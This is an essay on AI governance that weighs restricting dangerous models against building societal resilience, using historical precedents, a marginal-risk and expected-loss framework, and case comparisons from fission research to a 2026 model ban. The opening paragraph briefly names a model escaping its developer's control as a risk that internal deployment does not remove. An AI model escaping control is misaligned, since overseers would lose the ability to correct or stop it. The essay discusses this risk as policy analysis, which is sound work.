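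Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it. It does not stop employees from misusing the model, spies from stealing it or the model from escaping control. In its reply to the report, Anthropic said that internal use does not make a model safe. Keeping the model internal also leaves its owners with exclusive access, which makes a coup easier.

American policy is poorly prepared for models that developers don't plan to release. The 30-day period in the June order is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it has no start date for these models. Their developers may ask the government to assess them but don't have to. Leicht and Phillips-Robins likewise warn that rules about public release can miss serious risks from models used only inside companies.

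An internal-only model could still benefit outsiders if its developer used it to find security flaws and told defenders about them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the developer says nothing, the public gains no time to prepare. Other companies will eventually develop the same ability, and defenders will learn of it when somebody releases it or uses it against them.

### American companies and Chinese models

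On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models as an alternative.

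The report shows that customers can still get AI when American models are restricted, just as foreign buyers could still get encryption when American encryption was restricted. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can also keep using them whatever the developer or the Commerce Department decides. That must have made downloadable models more attractive after 12 June.

The chairs' remedy helps with dependence on China but not with misuse, because a terrorist can download an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one. If the American alternatives were better than Chinese ones, they would shorten the adaptation buffer for everybody.

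### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should concentrate on making society harder to hurt. They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. A much cheaper way to train models would break that barrier everywhere at once, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it. To maintain the barrier, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones.

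Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge amounts of unusual input until it breaks. These tools find flaws on a scale no human can match, yet nobody restricted them, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet first went through a bad period in which 15-year-olds brought down major websites.

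For cybersecurity, they recommend using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools, power grids and small government offices, which now lack the staff to do it themselves. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover much more than technology companies' products. Toner would add plans for restoring services after a large attack.

Since a biological attack takes more than information, Kapoor and Narayanan want DNA orders to be screened better, dangerous materials to be tracked, and trusted experts to try to make a weapon with AI's help and report the gaps they find. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring more widely for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens.

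DNA screening and materials tracking are also restrictions, since a gatekeeper can refuse a customer. The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore more about what to restrict than whether to restrict. Limiting general-purpose AI interferes with millions of people, while refusing to sell smallpox DNA interferes with very few.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that holding back advanced models may help in the short run. They say governments neglect resilience because it requires money from the legislature and cooperation between many agencies. The American government is not good at such cooperation, while a president can restrict a company with a letter.

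### When the threat arrives first

Resilience works only if people build the defence in time. Let D be the time it takes to build, W the warning people have before the first dangerous model exists, and L the lag until an equally dangerous model is available to everybody. If people start at the first warning, they are exposed for

D − W − L,

or not at all if this is negative.

If anyone can get similar hacking skills six months after the first model has them, a company that repairs its own software has more than enough time to fix its flaws. Anthropic reports that business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model.

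Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, does much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some had asked it to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected its scan to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all. Even if the maintainers had fixed all 75 in the roughly six weeks after the model's announcement, they would need more than six years to fix them all at that pace.

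Many of the reports were recent, so the pace of repairs must have risen, but it had to rise about twelvefold to finish within six or seven months. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking, one as skilled as Mythos Preview was due in October or early November. Hospitals also remain unprotected until they install the repairs.

Biological threats are harder still to prepare for. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks may have been enough for the owners of major software to prepare, but that vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take far longer. Suppose these defences take five years, the warning comes one year before the first dangerous model, and the lag is six months. People are then exposed for three and a half years. Restrictions that added a year to the lag would reduce this to two and a half years, while starting work on the defences two years earlier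 would instead reduce it to one and a half. On these figures, which are invented but not unreasonable, neither restriction nor resilience is enough alone, and doing both would still leave people exposed for six months.

Toner is pessimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She argued that the buffer for one threat, models that help novices make known pathogens, had already begun, citing OpenAI's own tests of a research tool it launched in February 2025. When defences take years to build, governments have to pay for them before anyone can show that a model does the damage, and Kapoor and Narayanan give good reasons to doubt that governments will.

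## Criteria for weighing the risks

Neither restriction nor resilience is enough alone, so someone has to decide case by case whether a restriction is worth imposing. Since the early 1980s, panels, legislators and scholars have proposed tests for this. Most concern the technology and its likely users, while a few concern the people who would control it.

### The Corson panel's four conditions

In August 1982, days before an optical engineering conference in San Diego, the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, was studying the problem at the time. In *What price security?*, Corson recalls that the panel's 19 members, who included a former NSA director and six current or former university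 presidents, agreed unanimously.

They recommended no restriction on access to university research, or on communication about it, unless the technology met all of these conditions, as the National Academies report sets them out:

1. It is "developing rapidly", and "the time from basic science to application is short".
2. It has "identifiable direct military applications", or it is a dual-use technology and the research concerns manufacturing methods.
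3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union "a significant near-term military advantage".
4. The United States is "the only source of information about the technology", or any friendly countries that could also supply it have equally secure controls.

The panel wanted no restrictions on monoclonal antibody research, which moved quickly but offered no military advance, or on aerodynamics, which had obvious military uses but was a mature science. If a project met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the government could write limits into the research contract. It could exclude nationals of certain countries from the project and take 60 days to request changes to a paper, but it could not veto publication.

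The panel set a high bar for restrictions because it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It thought the United States would stay ahead by discovering things faster than its rivals, which requires scientists to read and criticise one another's work. It also saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The Soviet Union had gained more from buying equipment, spying and illegal trade than from open scientific communication. The panel worried less about published results than about the practical know-how a visitor picks up by working in a laboratory for months.

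Security by accomplishment makes sense against a rival state that has to keep up. It does little against a terrorist, who needs only one sufficiently dangerous tool, even if the United States has since invented a better one. The third condition has a similar gap, because a virus that would infect an army's own soldiers gives no military advantage, however many people it could kill. One member, Harold Shapiro, noted that the report also took American defence policy as given (National Academies).

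President Reagan later cited the Corson panel in a directive that seemed to keep fundamental research as unrestricted as possible, although the Federation of American Scientists notes that the directive did not fully reflect the panel's advice.

### Foreign availability

American export law includes a test for whether buyers could get a controlled item from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* defines an item as having foreign availability when it is "available-in-fact" to a country from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

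A company refused a licence on national security grounds has 90 days to submit evidence that the product is available abroad, which can include a foreign manufacturer's catalogue. The commerce secretary must decide within four months. If the secretary agrees with the company, the government must approve the licence unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must then negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

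This test is excellent on paper, with definite questions, a deadline and a published result, but few companies seem to have used it. In its notice *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected two respondents, each needing about 255 hours to prepare a case. The rules are also outdated. In June 2026, their list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

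The government also waived the foreign-availability test for encryption, the product that most needed it. President Clinton made the exemption in 1996, when he moved encryption to the Commerce Department's control. In his order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, he argued that the foreign availability of encryption "cannot be made subject to public disclosure or judicial review" without endangering secrets. The argument had some merit, because a foreign product that the NSA could break was not really comparable to an American one that it couldn't, and the agency would not want to reveal which products it could break. But exporters had to trust the officials whose policy they were challenging.

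More fundamentally, the test gives a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree. A determined buyer may find a foreign substitute while most people use whatever comes with their computer. In 2018, Congress declared more cautiously that one country's controls on widely available items "generally are less effective" (U.S. Code).

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it for open-weight models as "the extent to which these models increase societal risk by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little risk if a textbook explains it equally well.

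Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed how much open-weight models added to the risk. The NTIA, which advises the American government on telecommunications and information policy, soon took the same approach in a report on open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "high-level consensus" in favour of this approach and adds that releasing a model can also reduce a risk.

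The NTIA acknowledged that measuring marginal risk would be "extremely difficult" even if we could predict perfectly how models will perform, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

How risky a new model appears also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1 per cent before AI, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. Each release appears to add little risk compared with the one before, but the yearly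 chance reaches 2.6 per cent after ten releases and nearly 11 per cent after 25.

The choice of baseline matters even more when rivals use one another as an excuse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2 per cent. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96 per cent, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

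Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) say in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a researcher should ignore the argument that somebody else will publish anyway, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a small field whose members listen to one another, but it is less useful to an American company whose Chinese competitor will publish regardless, because the company's restraint won't become the rule for the whole field.

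A closed model is a poor baseline for judging the risk of an open-weight one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the owner of a closed model can withdraw it quickly if it proves dangerous. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so it would add risk even if its abilities were exactly the same.

### The offence-defence balance

A release can help both attackers and defenders. Scholars of international relations use the term *offence-defence balance* for the relative ease of attacking and defending, usually with a particular weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge by comparing how much a publication would help each side.

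How much new knowledge helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained it anyway and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. For defenders, it also matters whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, and millions of computers install it automatically. Some viruses are much harder to defend against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Flaws in locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

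Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy. One of them objected to OpenAI's delay of several months because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. But the comparison is weak, because no software update can make readers immune to fake news.

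Some direct evidence about AI and software comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which studied the large American companies that received Claude Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing. Those companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without access, and repaired them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

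The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell only because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attackers achieved less. It also covers a situation in which selected defenders had the model and attackers did not, so it doesn't show what a general release would have done.

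A technology could help defenders overall and still be disastrous for some of them, such as small hospitals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws attention to poorly funded organisations with old computer systems, which face better-equipped attackers but can't use AI defences themselves. The overall balance between attack and defence is also a poor guide to the scale of the harm, since a single success can be intolerable if the attack is an engineered pandemic.

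### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Some restrictions need a stronger justification than others. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it responds to harms people expect and not to harms that have happened.
- It restricts the liberty of people "who are not directly responsible for the harms in question".
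- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention need not have all three, but the more of them it has, the stronger the case for it should be. An intervention is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive measure would be enough.

In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, so the burden no longer fell on everyone who shared such information.

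The first two features are too common to identify anything extraordinary. A licence for a nuclear power station has both, and so does the screening of DNA orders, which Kapoor and Narayanan support. The test therefore depends mainly on the third feature, which is also the main complaint in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. That article describes President Trump's June 2026 order on AI as part of a habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

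Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they don't say how much evidence it should require when proof would come only from a pandemic. Their most practical demand is that people who want extraordinary restrictions say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or prevent AI researchers from moving abroad.

### Criteria for the gatekeeper

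The same restriction can be tolerable under one gatekeeper and dangerous under another. Several safeguards make abuse harder, but each has failed at least once.

*Independent review* means that someone who doesn't answer to the gatekeeper sees the evidence. Officials often reply that the evidence is secret, but reviewers can get security clearances. All members of the Corson panel did, and six cleared at the highest level received the most sensitive briefings. The panel wrote a secret report and a public one. This works only if the government doesn't use clearances to choose friendly reviewers, and Oppenheimer's case shows how it can use them to exclude an unfriendly one.

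People also need *published standards* to know what the rules forbid. In the 1980s the Pentagon used a Militarily Critical Technologies List to decide which ideas scientists could share. *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) reports that the classified version had more than 700 pages, plus 10,000 pages of supporting documents, while the public version had 243 pages, so scientists risked prison for breaking rules they couldn't read. The full list reportedly included cigar-making machines and mattress fillers, which suggests that secrecy also protected it from ridicule. The classified test in the June 2026 order creates a similar problem for AI developers.

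An *appeal* is useful only if the gatekeeper has given a reason that somebody can dispute. The letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June contained no details. Two days later, a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A claim about a company's attitude is harder to disprove than one about its software, which the company can answer with a test.

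An *end date* forces the gatekeeper to make the case for a restriction again, but it does little if the gatekeeper has other powers that achieve the same thing. The law behind American controls on dual-use exports expired in August 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) explains that presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and using a different law. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018.

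Finally, there should be *rivals able to expose abuse*. They need enough skill and access to notice that something is wrong. Giving them that access conflicts with the purpose of a tight restriction, because each additional holder could leak the technology. Selective access can also weaken scrutiny by accident. Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. The researchers sensibly moved to where they could still compete, but this left fewer independent people examining the software of the companies Anthropic had chosen.

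### Comparing the expected losses

A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability of catastrophic misuse without the restriction.
- *r* is the share of that risk the restriction prevents.
- *M* is the loss if the misuse happens.
- *q* is the probability of lasting authoritarian control that the restriction adds.
- *A* is the loss from such control.
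- *C* is the benefit people forgo because of the restriction.

Without the restriction, the expected loss from misuse is p·M. The restriction cuts this by r·p·M, but it adds an expected loss of q·A and costs C. It is therefore worth imposing if

r·p·M > q·A + C.

Most of the other criteria help estimate one of these quantities. If buyers can get the same technology abroad, r is small. If a release adds little to existing dangers, the restriction has little risk to prevent. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, r may be negative, because restricting it makes people less safe. Good safeguards on the gatekeeper reduce q.

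With invented numbers, suppose that p is 4 per cent, r is 0.5, q is 1 per cent and C is zero. The restriction then prevents an expected loss of 0.02M and adds one of 0.01A, so it is worth imposing only if A is less than 2M. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | p | r | q | Restrict only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 0.5 | 1% | A is less than 2M |
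| The technology leaks | 4% | 0.1 | 1% | A is less than 0.4M |
| The gatekeeper is better controlled | 4% | 0.5 | 0.1% | A is less than 20M |
| Misuse is less likely | 0.4% | 0.5 | 1% | A is less than 0.2M |

The forgone benefit alone can be enough to rule out a restriction. If C is 0.5 per cent of M, the limit at the starting point falls from 2M to 1.5M. With leakage, the restriction would prevent a loss of only 0.004M and forgo a benefit of 0.005M, so it would be a mistake even if there were no danger of tyranny.

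### What the formula hides

Nobody knows p or q to within a factor of ten, and the table shows that a tenfold error can reverse the decision. Caplan guesses that the risk of a lasting world dictatorship from all causes is half a per cent per century. A value of 1 per cent for the *added* risk from a single restriction is therefore very high, unless the restriction is something like worldwide surveillance. For a 60-day review of scientific papers, q must be close to zero. Narrow restrictions are much easier to justify under the formula than sweeping ones.

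Guessing the probabilities is still better than leaving them out, as the judge in the *Progressive* case largely did when he compared the two errors he might make. If one side multiplies a tiny probability by the harm of civilisation ending, the other can do the same with permanent tyranny, and neither calculation is useful.

People often prefer the reversible choice when they are unsure, but neither choice here is safely reversible, because published weights can't be recalled and restricting access could help create a dictatorship that is hard to remove. Publication is final on the first day, though, whereas a gatekeeper usually needs time to turn a restriction into unchallenged power. This favours a short delay, provided that people learn something from it. Waiting six months to test a model makes sense if the tests would reveal whether it is safe to release, but otherwise people will face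 the same choice when the six months are over.

The formula also treats a restriction as a single decision, although the restriction's value changes over time. Suppose p and q are yearly figures, A equals M, C is zero, and leakage halves r every year. With p at 4 per cent and q at 1 per cent, the restriction prevents an expected loss of 0.02M in the first year and adds an expected loss of 0.01M. In the second year the two are equal, and from the third year the restriction does more harm than good. An end date matters because supporters will still be able to point to the danger that originally justified the restriction.

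The hardest disagreement is about A and M themselves. If M is human extinction, A depends on how much of the future's value a permanent dictatorship would destroy. Someone who thinks it would destroy half should support the restriction at the starting point, where the limit is 2M, but oppose it with leakage, where the limit is 0.4M. Someone who thinks it would destroy a tenth should support the restriction in both cases. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make A larger than M.

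But most catastrophes would not cause human extinction. Suppose a pandemic killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and the survivors rebuilt. A permanent world dictatorship could easily be more than twice as bad, because it would also harm every later generation. Yet every totalitarian regime that has fallen seemed strong for a time. If there is an even chance that people would soon overthrow a supposedly permanent dictatorship, A should be about half as large.

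### Five cases

The criteria lead to different conclusions when applied to real restrictions. The Corson panel wrote its conditions for university research, with the Soviet Union as the rival, so applying them to other cases means replacing the Soviet Union with whoever posed the danger.

| | Fission research, 1939 | *Progressive* article, 1979 | Public-key encryption, 1990s | H5N1 papers, 2012 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
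|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corson conditions | Not met: France had the same result | Not met: an old technology the Soviet Union already had | Not met: many foreign suppliers | Not met: little military value | Not met: a Chinese model found the same flaws |
| Available elsewhere? | Yes | Yes, to any state with hydrogen bombs | Yes | No, only two known groups had made such viruses | Yes for the flaws in question, less clearly for the whole model |
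| Marginal risk | Some, by saving rivals time | Very small | Small for determined criminals | Uncertain, possibly large | Small for the flaws in question |
| Offence-defence balance | Favours attack | Favours attack | Favours defence | Disputed | Depends on who has access |
| Marks of an extraordinary intervention | One: scientists restrained themselves | Two: a court decided | At least two: officials had wide discretion | Two: an advisory board reviewed the papers | All three |
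| Safeguards on the gatekeeper | No official gatekeeper yet | Judge and right of appeal, but some secret evidence | Weak: little access to courts | Fairly good: outside experts and a published vote | Poor: no published reasons, appeal process or end date |

The Corson conditions would have ruled out all five restrictions. That counts in the conditions' favour in the cases of encryption and the *Progressive* article, but it is a serious weakness in the cases of fission and bird flu, which involved the greatest danger.

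In 1939, foreign availability was a reason not to withhold fission results, since physicists in Paris could publish whatever Columbia withheld, but the offence-defence balance was a reason to try, since there was no defence against an atomic bomb. The expected-loss comparison favours Szilard's proposal to delay publication, because a voluntary delay did little harm and gave nobody power over the public, and even a small chance of slowing Germany down was worth having. Its success depended on the other laboratories joining. Joliot refused, but the later secrecy about carbon shows how valuable withholding a result could be.

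The article on the hydrogen bomb is an easier case because any country able to use the information could have worked it out for itself. The marginal risk was therefore tiny, however large M is.

Encryption mainly protects people, so the export controls on it would have been questionable even if the United States had been the only supplier.

The bird flu papers are the hardest of the five. The decision depended on how many people could make the virus only with the full papers, and on whether knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in time to act. Neither was known. The advisory board's members read the same manuscripts and still split over one of them, so better criteria would probably not have produced agreement. Restricting the papers would not have reduced the risk of an accident in the laboratories that already had the virus, so r was zero for that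 risk.

Two facts count heavily against the ban on Fable 5. Other models could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic, and the company could change or switch off Fable 5 at any time. If either had not been true, the case for acting quickly would have been much stronger.

Suppose instead that a company was about to publish the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, when no similar model was available and vaccines were years away. Foreign availability, marginal risk and the offence-defence balance would then all favour restriction. Restriction would still be precautionary and burden people who had done nothing wrong, but the government could at least publish its reasons, allow an appeal and set an end date. Those safeguards would matter more than they did for Fable 5, because the restriction might have to last until the vaccines were ready.
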